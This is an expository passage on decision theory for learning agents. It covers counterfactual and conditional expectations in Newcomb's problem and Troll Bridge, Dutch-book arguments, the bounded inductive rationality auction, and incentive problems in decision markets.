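With basic counterfactuals, a false belief can persist even when the agent sometimes takes each action. Demski's example is a repeated Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor. The small box holds $1. The big box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box ("one-boxing"), and nothing if it expects the agent to take both ("two-boxing").

Let p be the market's probability that the agent will one-box. Two traders disagree about the payoffs:

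- The causal trader thinks the agent's choice can't affect what is in the big box. It expects 10p from one-boxing and 1 + 10p from two-boxing.
- The logical trader thinks the prediction goes with the choice. It expects 10 from one-boxing and 1 from two-boxing.

The logical trader is always right about the action the agent takes. But if the market is sure that the agent will two-box, the causal trader also expects 1 from two-boxing, so the result gives neither an advantage. They disagree only about one-boxing, which the agent doesn't do.

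The market can be unsure when the value of later rounds makes the two actions look about equally good overall. If p is 0.5, the causal trader expects 5 from one-boxing and 6 from two-boxing. It has most of the money, so these are also the market's prices. The logical trader thinks one-boxing is underpriced and two-boxing is overpriced, so it buys a contract on the payoff of one-boxing for 5 and sells one on the payoff of two-boxing for 6.

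The agent one-boxes and gets 10. By the axiom, the contract on one-boxing rises to 10, and the logical trader gains 5. But the causal trader has now learned that the big box was full. It concludes that the agent would have got 11 by taking both boxes and moves the price of the two-boxing contract from 6 to 11. The logical trader sold that contract at 6, so it loses 5.

No agent can get 11 from this predictor. But the agent didn't two-box this round and can't go back and do so, so nothing ever tests the price of 11.

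Refunded conditional contracts give a different result, because a bet on the untaken action is simply void.

| Logical trader's gain or loss | The agent one-boxes and gets 10 | The agent two-boxes and gets 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic counterfactual, bet on one-boxing | +5 | −5 |
| Basic counterfactual, bet on two-boxing | −5 | +5 |
| Total with basic counterfactuals | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional contract on one-boxing | +5 | 0 (refund) |
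| Conditional contract on two-boxing | 0 (refund) | +5 |
| Total with conditional contracts | +5 | +5 |

With conditional contracts, the logical trader gains 5 every time and eventually takes over the market. With basic counterfactuals and equal stakes, it breaks even. The causal trader prices two-boxing at 1 more than one-boxing before and after each round, so a bet against that difference never makes money. If the logical trader had staked more on two-boxing than on one-boxing, it would have lost money in this round despite being right. Demski concludes that the logical trader doesn't seem able to profit, but leaves open whether it must lose money or can break even.

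A commenter doubted that the price of the untaken action has to move. If each trader bought a fixed amount when the price was below its valuation and sold a fixed amount when the price was above it, a range of prices would balance the market. The two-boxing contract could then stay at 6, and the logical trader would keep its gain. Demski answered that a dominant causal trader would treat the agent's choice as information and update the price. He added that he hadn't proved that the causal trader survives, but had tried and failed to show that it would lose.

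Eisenstat at one point defended the market's behaviour as reasonable, because the agent might suspect that the predictor fills the big box only when the agent one-boxes as an experiment, and would leave it empty if the agent did so for the money. No experiment could refute this suspicion, just as no exploratory crossing could refute the pessimist's beliefs about the troll's bridge. Demski accepts that such a suspicion makes learning impossible, but he doesn't think it justifies a learning rule that always favours the causal trader. He thinks an agent should be able to learn the value of one-boxing by trying it.

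### The Dutch-book argument

Demski also has a general argument that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional expectations. It relies on a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one even though together they guarantee a loss.

Suppose an agent in the same Newcomb problem uses the causal trader's counterfactuals and thinks it is 50% likely to one-box. Its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is 5. Its conditional expectation is 10, because it would expect a full box if it learned that it one-boxes.

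Before the agent decides, a bookie offers it a contract for $2. If the agent one-boxes, the contract pays the amount the agent gets from the boxes, minus $5. If the agent two-boxes, the contract pays nothing. The agent values the contract at 0.5 × ($10 − $5) = $2.50 and buys it.

While the agent is deciding, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for $1. The agent now uses counterfactual expectations. If it considers one-boxing, it expects 5 from the boxes, so it expects the contract to pay nothing. If it considers two-boxing, the contract is worthless. It therefore sells in either case and loses $1 overall.

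If the counterfactual expectation is higher than the conditional one, the bookie can sell the opposite contract. The argument has five premises:

1. Before deciding, the agent gives the action some positive probability.
2. A bet made before the decision is worth what the agent's ordinary probabilities imply, which makes the conditional expectation the relevant one.
3. While deciding, the agent values everything by counterfactual expectations, including the contract.
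4. Trading the contract doesn't change what the agent does or what its actions bring.
5. A rational agent doesn't accept a guaranteed loss from a bookie who knows no more than it does.

If all five hold, then the two expectations must be equal for every action the agent might take.

The main limitation is that the action must have a positive probability. An agent that has worked out what it will do gives every other action a probability of zero. A contract on one of those actions is worth nothing from the start, so the agent won't buy it. Demski accepts this but thinks realistic agents are rarely certain of their own choices.

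A small positive probability still gives little protection. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version of the argument, the agent's loss is proportional to the probability of the action. If the agent had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of one-boxing, the same contract would be worth half a cent. An agent with a bad prior most needs correcting about actions it almost never takes, but a logical inductor could tolerate a large gap between the two expectations for those actions because it only has to avoid unlimited losses.

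The reason the probability is positive can also matter. If the agent one-boxes only when an exploration rule forces it to, the contract has value only because of those forced rounds. When the agent two-boxes by choice, the contract is worthless on that round, so the agent can reasonably sell it back. Demski replies that he is criticizing causal choice as advice for any agent, including one that explores. Advising such an agent to sell the contract regardless of which action it is considering would be a mistake.

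Some critics say the agent changes its mind only because it learns which action it is taking. But the agent sells the contract whatever it learns, and it could have foreseen this before paying $2. Others question whether the bets leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, since a contract on one-boxing gives it a reason to one-box. Demski answers by making the stakes tiny. He admits this isn't fully convincing, although ordinary Dutch-book arguments also assume that the bets don't affect behaviour.

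In the discussion of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Vanessa Kosoy asked why an agent should care about bets that nobody in its environment can offer. Demski called this a weakness of the approach, but defended Dutch-book arguments because they often lead to principles that seem right for other reasons.

Philosophers have made similar arguments. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a single decision in which causal choice loses money on average, then extend it to a series of bets that guarantees a loss. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a Dutch book from the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about someone who may be woken more than once without remembering it. The paper argues that causal choice fails because it lets outcomes the agent knows are impossible influence the decision. The $11 from two-boxing is one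 such outcome.

The two expectations can also be made to agree without giving up two-boxing. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz notes that some philosophers think a deliberating agent should treat its choice as no evidence about the past. The agent would then assign the same probability to the big box being full whichever action it considered, so its conditional expectations would also favour two-boxing. But after a thousand rounds with a perfect predictor, the agent would have to ignore an obvious pattern in its own results to do this.

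### The logical Troll Bridge

A problem that Eisenstat devised shows why using conditional expectations alone can go badly wrong, even though dropping counterfactuals would be the simplest solution if counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal.

In the *Troll Bridge* version, the agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely, 0 if it stays, and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge while it crosses. The troll does this if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", meaning any reason except that crossing looks like a good idea, whereas the troll in the earlier bridge problem punished exploration.

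The agent gives probability 1 to anything it can prove in its logic and probability 0 to anything it can refute. It follows the chicken rule, which makes it take either action, crossing or staying, if it gives that action probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and it stays if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

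If the agent's logic is consistent, the chicken rule never makes it cross. So the agent could cross because it expected to get 10, and the bridge would hold. But it never crosses, because of the following proof. Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent is then certain of S, so crossing looks worse to it than staying.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. It can't have done so because crossing looked better, so the chicken rule must have made it cross.
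3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if S has a proof, crossing leads to −10, which means that S is true.
5. The agent's logic can prove step 4, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S.

The agent finds this proof, becomes certain that crossing would mean disaster, and so never crosses. S is then vacuously true, like the spurious counterfactuals in the five-and-ten problem.

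The proof doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks its logic is to fail. If the agent thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion, one would expect it to value crossing at 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98, but its conditional expectation is −10. It would still refuse to cross if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit, because it treats an explosion as certain if it crosses.

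So a good prior doesn't help, and neither does experience. In *Troll Bridge*, an agent gets its beliefs from a logical inductor and explores with a small probability, and the troll also punishes exploration. The agent may cross by choice for a long time, getting 10 each time, but it stops once the inductor's beliefs reflect the proof. An optimist with the same record would usually have kept crossing against the earlier troll.

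One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because it shouldn't cross if crossing would show that its logic is broken. The reply was an analogy to chess. Suppose a player rejects a move because only a lunatic would make it, and she assumes that after making it she would play the rest of the game like a lunatic. She has learned nothing about the move. To judge it, she first has to work out what would happen if she made it and kept playing sanely. Demski and Garrabrant's agent makes the same mistake when it refuses to go right because of cosmic rays.

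Dropping the chicken rule would remove step 2 of the proof, but it would allow the spurious proofs that the rule was meant to block. Loosening the connection between the market and logic might also help. For example, if traders could place only limited bets, a proof of S might not push the price all the way down, and step 1 would fail. Demski finds this solution worrying because strengthening the connection would improve the agent's beliefs but make its decisions much worse.

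### How separate counterfactuals block the proof

Suppose the agent chooses by basic counterfactuals, and its counterfactual expectation for crossing is 10. If S had a proof, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10, because the axiom applies only to what happens when the agent actually crosses.

The agent could then cross because crossing looked good, even if S had a proof. The troll would leave the bridge alone, and the agent would get 10. Step 2 no longer follows, so Löb's theorem doesn't provide a proof of S. Without that proof, the conditional expectation can also stay at 10.

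The two expectations therefore agree in reality, so a bookie has nothing to exploit. They differ only in the imagined case where S has a proof, and this difference is enough to block the argument.

A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski thinks this would make the problem uninteresting. Agents that choose by conditional expectations don't cross, and the troll would punish all other agents, so no agent could cross safely.

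A commenter raised a harder objection. Suppose the agent works out its counterfactuals in a separate system of reasoning, X, and the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X is similar enough to ordinary logic, the proof can be repeated inside X. According to the commenter, X must therefore also lack some ordinary rule of inference, and nobody has said which one.

Demski agreed that this is a serious concern. His counterfactuals avoid the problem only because so few rules constrain them. Even a market that starts with no built-in logic could become vulnerable if it came to believe strongly in a system like ordinary arithmetic. He said he was making it permissible for a rational agent to cross, but that the wrong distribution of wealth among the traders could still keep it from crossing.

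The commenter also described an agent that starts out believing it would get −10 by crossing, and so never crosses. Nothing in the axiom makes this agent less rational than one that starts out believing it would get 10. With separate counterfactuals, the failure therefore depends on the prior, whereas before it happened under every prior. This is progress, but the pessimistic agent still has the familiar problem of needing a reason to try crossing.

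### Agreement in the limit

Demski proposes adding rules that make counterfactual and conditional expectations approach each other as evidence comes in, but don't force them to be equal at every moment. In particular, a proof that crossing leads to −10 must not automatically lower the counterfactual expectation for crossing.

He hopes that curiosity would do much to bring the agent's two expectations for an action into agreement. If they kept disagreeing, a patient agent that didn't fear a trap would have a reason to take the action and see which was right, so it would keep testing the action until they agreed. An agent that is impatient or fears a trap might never test the action, and its expectations could disagree forever.

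One option is to find further axioms for basic counterfactuals that let the logical trader win in Newcomb's problem and still allow the agent to cross the bridge. Nobody has found such axioms.

The other option is a new kind of conditional contract. The ordinary kind is vulnerable to the troll because a trader can build it from separate shares. Once S has a proof, the share of "the agent crosses and gets 10" becomes worthless, so the price of the conditional contract has to fall too.

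Demski suggests sealing the contract so that traders can't split it into parts. A trader that relied on the proof of S could bet that crossing leads to −10, but it would be paid only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. If the agent kept crossing safely, the trader would lose. The contract would still be refunded if the agent stayed, so the logical trader would keep its advantage in Newcomb's problem.

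This would mean giving up the standard formula for conditional probability. Demski says the sealed contract "sounds like a huge hack". The contract would probably still need the chicken rule, because it can't provide usable expectations for actions with zero probability. The refund also protects the wealthy pessimist again in the five-and-ten problem, unless the agent finds its own reasons to take the 10.

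*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* contains no finished version of either option and no theorem showing that such an agent learns. A later commenter outlined a theory meant to cross the bridge and keep the two expectations consistent, but had not fully formalised it and had no theory of learning for it. Other readers asked whether anyone had attempted the missing mathematics, but no one answered.

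### Feedback on untaken actions

A human supervisor might be able to tell the agent what an untaken action would have done. Demski came to this idea through a result of Eisenstat's about "tiling", which means that an agent keeps its important properties over time, even if it can change itself. The result requires feedback on counterfactuals, which an agent can't get on its own.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several kinds of updateless agent. These results concern whether agents keep their way of choosing, and don't supply the missing theory of how beliefs about untaken actions improve.

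Human feedback would have to be sparse, since people won't want to assess every alternative to every decision. Demski suggests that the supervisor look for and correct counterfactual expectations that seem badly wrong. If a supervisor's answers settled the bets in the small market described earlier, ten correct answers would shift the price as far as the ten forced trials did, and the agent wouldn't have to take the 10 before it chose to. Kosoy's adviser has to perform an action to show that it is safe, but this supervisor only has to know what the action would do, which would be a great advantage if the action might be a trap.

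It is hard to decide what to ask people. Demski doubts that they are good at assigning numerical rewards, and thinks they would be even worse at estimating an action's total utility, which requires predicting its long-term effects. Approval is easier to give, but an agent that only seeks approval makes less use of its own model of the world. He also considers letting people set upper and lower limits on utility and tighten them over time, though he thinks this is unrealistic.

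The supervisor might also be wrong. Demski would like to model her as a logical inductor, whose early judgements can be terrible but improve with more thought. The agent would then treat her feedback as evidence of what she will eventually conclude. He assumes throughout that nobody has manipulated the feedback.

In Newcomb's problem, even an honest and well-informed supervisor may not settle what the untaken action would have earned. If the agent one-boxes, gets $10 and asks what it would have got by taking both boxes, a supervisor who favours causal choice will answer $11, while one who thinks the prediction would have changed with the choice will answer $1.

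## Markets in which hypotheses bid to choose the action

An agent may not need to know what an untaken action would have earned. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of choice in which only the action taken has a reward. Programs compete for the right to choose the action, rather than the agent pricing every action and picking the highest. A program that wins by promising too high a reward loses money.

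### What the theory requires

On each round, the agent picks one option from a finite list and estimates its reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The designer decides which hypotheses the agent has to consider, for example all programs that run within some time limit.

A *boundedly rational inductive agent* has to meet two conditions.

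- No overestimation: take the agent's estimate minus its reward on each round, and average this over the first T rounds. As T grows, the average must end up at or below zero, or come as close to zero as one likes.
- Coverage: the agent "rejects" a hypothesis on any round when the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. An agent that rejects a hypothesis infinitely often needs evidence against it from a test set, a set of rounds on which the agent took the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over these tests. Across the rounds of rejection, the record must fall towards minus infinity.

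The ban on overestimation does little by itself. An agent that always takes the 5 and correctly estimates its reward satisfies it.

Coverage rules this agent out. Suppose the 5 gives a reward of 0.5 and the 10 gives 1, and one hypothesis always recommends the 10 and promises 1. Whenever the agent takes the 10, the reward equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero. The record is also zero if the agent never tests the hypothesis. The agent therefore can't justify rejecting the hypothesis infinitely often, and from some round onwards its own estimate must be 1.

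Since the agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run, its average reward must also approach 1. If it takes the 5 on a share s of rounds, its average reward is 1 − 0.5s, so s must approach zero. The agent therefore recovers regardless of its initial beliefs, without needing random exploration.

### The auction

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction on every round.

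1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less.
2. The highest bidder chooses the action, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward from that round. The losers pay nothing.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance, whether it won or lost.

The hypotheses start with no wealth. In the paper's example of an allowance rule, the i-th hypothesis on the list receives 1/(n × i²) on round n. The sum of each hypothesis's allowances grows without limit, so no run of losses can permanently keep it from bidding. But the total given to all hypotheses on round n is about 1.64/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

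The agent overestimates when a winner pays more than it gets back. Winners can't go into debt, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. Over the first million rounds, the allowance totals about 24 units, or 0.000024 per round.

The auction also meets the coverage condition. A hypothesis that promised more than the winning bid must have lacked the money to bid more. Its allowances never end, so if this happens infinitely often, it must have lost money by winning auctions and delivering less than it promised.

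Suppose three hypotheses compete in the five-and-ten problem, with rewards in dollars and a maximum reward of $20. The incumbent recommends taking the $5 and promises $5, the newcomer recommends taking the $10 and promises $10, and the liar recommends taking the $5 and promises $20. They start with $50, $12 and $41 respectively. The table leaves out the allowances.

| Round | Incumbent's bid | Newcomer's bid | Liar's bid | The agent takes | Liar's wealth afterwards |
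|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $10 | $20 | the 5 | $26 |
| 2 | $5 | $10 | $20 | the 5 | $11 |
| 3 | $5 | $10 | $11 | the 5 | $5 |
| 4 onwards | $5 | $10 | $5 | the 10 | $5 |

From round 4, the newcomer pays $10 and gets $10 back each time, so it still has $12 and keeps winning. The liar can win again only when its allowances have raised its wealth above $10, and each win then costs it more than $5. If the liar is third on the list, its allowances total about $32 over the first million rounds, enough for about six more wins.

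The agent has to run many hypotheses at once, so it needs somewhat more computing time than any one of them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in any interesting case. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in time, it could always recommend a different action and promise the maximum reward. The agent would keep rejecting that hypothesis without ever testing it.

### Why a pessimist cannot block an action

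In the market of conditional contracts, a wealthy trader could keep the 10 looking worthless because its stake was refunded whenever the agent took the 5. The auction gives hypotheses no way to bet against the 10. A hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises no reward bids zero and loses.

A hypothesis backing the 5 can stop the newcomer only by bidding more than $10 for a round that pays $5, so it loses more than $5 each time. A pessimist with $990 could do this for fewer than 200 rounds, whereas with conditional contracts the same $990 was enough to block the 10 forever.

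Early bad luck also no longer has a permanent effect. In the earlier choice between A and B, one greedy agent in four gave up B for good, although B succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose a hypothesis recommends B and promises a reward of 0.75. A few early failures may use up its wealth, but its allowances eventually pay for more tries. Its rewards average 0.8, so in the long run it makes a profit and can always afford its bid.

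In the repeated Newcomb problem, the causal trader's claim that two-boxing would have brought $11 was never tested, but the auction tests it. A hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and promises $11 wins the round, pays $11 and gets $1. One that recommends one-boxing and promises $10 gets exactly $10, so the agent learns to one-box. Oesterheld and colleagues say their agents generally favor evidential choice, which a defender of causal choice would count against the theory.

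In another problem, one option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option, and 0 if it doesn't. Whichever option the agent picks, the other would have paid more, so no deterministic agent can make its regret per round shrink to zero. But a hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 0.5 is always accurate, so the agent settles on that option.

An agent that can randomise unpredictably can keep its regret low, but Oesterheld and colleagues argue that low regret is sometimes the wrong aim. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes the first option gets a reward of 0.75 but has regret, because the second option would have given it 1. An agent that always takes the second option gets only 0.25 but has zero regret, because the first option would have given it no more.

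### Random and pseudo-random payoffs

If an option's payoffs are independent random draws with a mean that a program can compute quickly, then with probability one the agent's average reward ends up at least as high as that mean. The proof uses hypotheses that recommend the option and promise slightly less than its mean. Over infinitely many tests, such a hypothesis earns more than it promised, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent also can't overvalue the option forever, because that would break the rule against overestimation.

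The same holds for payoffs that are fixed in advance but too hard to predict. Suppose that on round t, one option pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π and the other pays a known amount x that changes from round to round. Someone with unlimited computing power would calculate the digit, but an agent that can't do better than guessing should value it at 0.5. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to do this. It takes the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known amount when x is above 0.5, except on a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

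This result requires the payoffs to look random to the agent itself, not only to its hypotheses. The agent decides when to test a hypothesis, so if it could predict the digits, it might test the hypothesis only on rounds when the digit is 0.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can go wrong if it simply follows the policy with the highest average reward so far, without using promises. Suppose the agent chooses from a different list of numbers each round and receives the number it picks. One policy picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest if none is above 0.5. If the agent happens to test the first policy mostly on rounds when every number is below 0.5, the second will have the higher average even though it is worse. Promises correct for this because each policy can promise less on a poor round, and the agent compares the reward with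 what the policy promised for that round.

### When such agents play each other

Promises don't remove all bias from testing when another player's behaviour depends on whether a test is taking place. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. (Dividing by 3 would bring these payoffs into the theory's range.) A player who defects gets at least 1, whatever the other does.

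Oesterheld and colleagues prove a "folk theorem", the game theory term for a result showing that a wide range of outcomes is possible. For any mixture of outcomes that gives each player more on average than the most she could guarantee herself with a single fixed action, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents will converge to that mixture or arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, any such agent gets at least the guaranteed amount in the long run, provided its hypotheses include the very simplest ones.

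The agents in the proof can keep cooperating as follows. Each always estimates its reward at 1.5. On 90% of rounds, chosen by a joint random draw that no hypothesis can predict, both cooperate and neither tests anything. On the remaining rounds, one player tries an action while the other defects, which is the most damaging response in this game.

A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 2.5 is tested only on those rounds. It earns 1 each time, so its record worsens and the agent may keep rejecting it. Defecting on an ordinary round would have earned the agent 3. Meanwhile, each player averages at least 1.8, so an estimate of 1.5 is not too high.

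Players in a repeated game might cooperate to protect their future payoffs, but these agents don't, because they consider only the current round's reward. Fictitious play, in which each player responds to how often the other has chosen each action, always ends in mutual defection here, and so does learning by minimising regret. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore count the folk theorem in favour of their theory.

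But the theorem also covers bad outcomes. A mixture of 99% mutual defection and 1% mutual cooperation gives each player an average of 1.01, which is enough to qualify. Another mixture that qualifies has both players cooperate on 60% of rounds and the first exploit the second on the rest, which gives them averages of 2.4 and 1.2. The agents in all these cases meet the same two conditions and have unlimited experience, yet they reach different outcomes, so the way agents start out and choose their tests can have a permanent effect. However, the proof constructs agents specifically to reach a given outcome, and it doesn't show how often agents that use the auction would get stuck near mutual defection.

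In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld says that even a very capable agent can end up in a bad equilibrium, because each player may be responding perfectly to the others. He adds that people have had a long time to practise with each other and keep the conventions that work, whereas AI systems might face each other with no such history.

### How long recovery takes

When the agent plays alone, starting conditions can still greatly delay recovery. Suppose the incumbent is first on the list and the first hypothesis to recommend the $10 action is further down. That hypothesis needs just over $5 to outbid the incumbent, and until it wins, its only income is its allowances. One win is enough, because it pays about $5, receives $10 and can then afford its full bid in every later round.

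| Position on the list | Rounds needed if allowances fall as 1/n | Rounds needed if they fall as 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 31 | 7 |
| 6 | 4,550 | 27 |
| 10 | 40 billion | 175 |
| 20 | 10⁴³ | 2,574 |

The order of the list therefore works much like a prior. A designer can shorten the wait by letting the allowances fall more slowly, for example as 1/√n, which still meets the paper's requirements. But hypotheses that overestimate rewards then get more money too, and the limit on average overestimation over the first million rounds rises from about 0.05 cents per round to about 6.6 cents. Choosing between fast and slow exploration schedules involves the same trade-off, though here the money goes to actions for which some hypothesis predicts a high reward.

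The guarantees also apply to averages over all rounds, so the agent can keep making mistakes forever on a sparse set of rounds. Suppose a liar is first on the list and receives $20/n on round n. It recommends the 5 and promises $11 on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and promises nothing on the others. Each win costs it $6, but it collects about $14 in allowances before the next one. It can therefore outbid the newcomer on those rounds forever, and the agent still counts as having recovered.

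### Warnings have no force either

The auction gives a pessimistic hypothesis no way to block an action, even when the hypothesis is correct. Suppose the 10 is a trap that leaves the agent with no reward on that round or any later one. A hypothesis that predicts this can recommend the 5 and promise $5, but another hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises $10 will outbid it as soon as it can afford to, and the agent will take the 10.

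After that, the agent easily meets both conditions, because every option gives zero reward, the agent's estimates fall towards zero, and any hypothesis that promises more builds up a record of overestimating. The theorem on guaranteed payoffs doesn't help, because it covers only what the available options guarantee on each round, and after the trap no option guarantees anything.

Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agent aims for the best reward in the present round, whatever the consequences for later decisions. If an action paid $10 and then trapped the agent, the hypothesis that recommended it would still have kept its promise. A hypothesis that recommends giving up $5 now for a larger reward next week receives nothing today, and if another hypothesis wins next week's auction, that one receives the reward.

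### Decision markets

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts forecast what would happen under each available option. The decision maker uses the forecasts to choose an option, and the markets on the other options become void. A known weakness of these conditional contracts is that forecasts about the rejected options are never tested.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager choosing between two developers. Current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%.

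Suppose the market pays an expert $1,000 times the amount by which she reduces the squared error of the forecast. If she raises A's forecast to 70% and the manager hires A, she gains $70 if A finishes on time and loses $130 if A is late. If she believes 70% is right, she expects to gain $10. In an ordinary forecasting market, this payment rule rewards honesty because no other forecast would give her a higher expected payment.

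If she is honest here, though, the manager hires B and she earns nothing. If she also lowers B's forecast to 69%, the manager hires A and she expects her $10. Her false forecast about B costs her nothing because, as *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out, trading in a void market has no financial effect on the trader. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) first formalised this problem. It proved that if the decision maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule of the usual kind can make honest forecasting every expert's best policy.

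Chen and colleagues prove that an honest forecast can be each expert's uniquely best report only if every option has some chance of being selected. Suppose one option has no chance of being selected, and two experts disagree only about that option. Any given report then has the same expected payment for both. If one expert's honest report pays less than the other's, she does better by copying the other's report, and if the two pay the same, neither has a reason to prefer her own. So no payment rule can make both strictly prefer honesty.

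If every option has a chance of being selected, dividing each payment by the selected option's probability of selection can give the expert an incentive to forecast honestly. The table shows what the expert receives for raising A's forecast from 60% to 70%.

| Chance of hiring A | Payment if A is hired and on time | Payment if A is hired and late | Expected payment overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $70 | −$130 | $10 |
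| 10% | $700 | −$1,300 | $10 |
| 1% | $7,000 | −$13,000 | $10 |

If A has a 1% chance of being hired, the expert's forecast about A counts only one time in a hundred, but it counts a hundred times as much. She expects $10 whichever developer is the favourite, so she has no reason to influence the choice. Lowering the forecast for B to 69% would now cost her $12.10 on average, even if it reduced B's chance of being hired to 1%.

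Giving every option a chance is a form of ε-exploration, and the scaling makes up for the refunds that protected pessimists. But the scaling doesn't make an unlikely option come up more often. If an option has a 1% chance of being chosen at each decision, there is still an even chance that it won't be chosen in the first 69 decisions.

The decision maker's worst possible loss grows without limit as the smallest probability of choosing any action approaches zero. In this example, a manager who can pay out at most $7,000 has to give A at least a 1% chance. Chen and colleagues also doubt that a manager would keep a promise to occasionally hire the developer who looks worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) therefore asks experts to forecast a substitute quantity, so the decision maker can choose without randomising. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules*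 also avoids randomising, by scoring several experts against each other in a zero-sum contest, which removes their incentive to influence the choice.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a firm that always follows its expert's recommendation. If the firm pays the expert for accurate forecasts of the outcome, he may recommend a bad option with a certain result over a good one that is hard to predict. They prove that the firm can give him a strict incentive to report the best option and its expected value, but not any further detail about its possible outcomes. The firm does this by giving or selling him shares in the project, so that he profits when it goes well.

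When there are several experts, the firm must also stop them from short-selling, which would let them profit if the project failed. The auction among hypotheses has the same structure. The winner buys the reward from its recommendation at the price it promised, and the losers can't bet that the reward will be lower.
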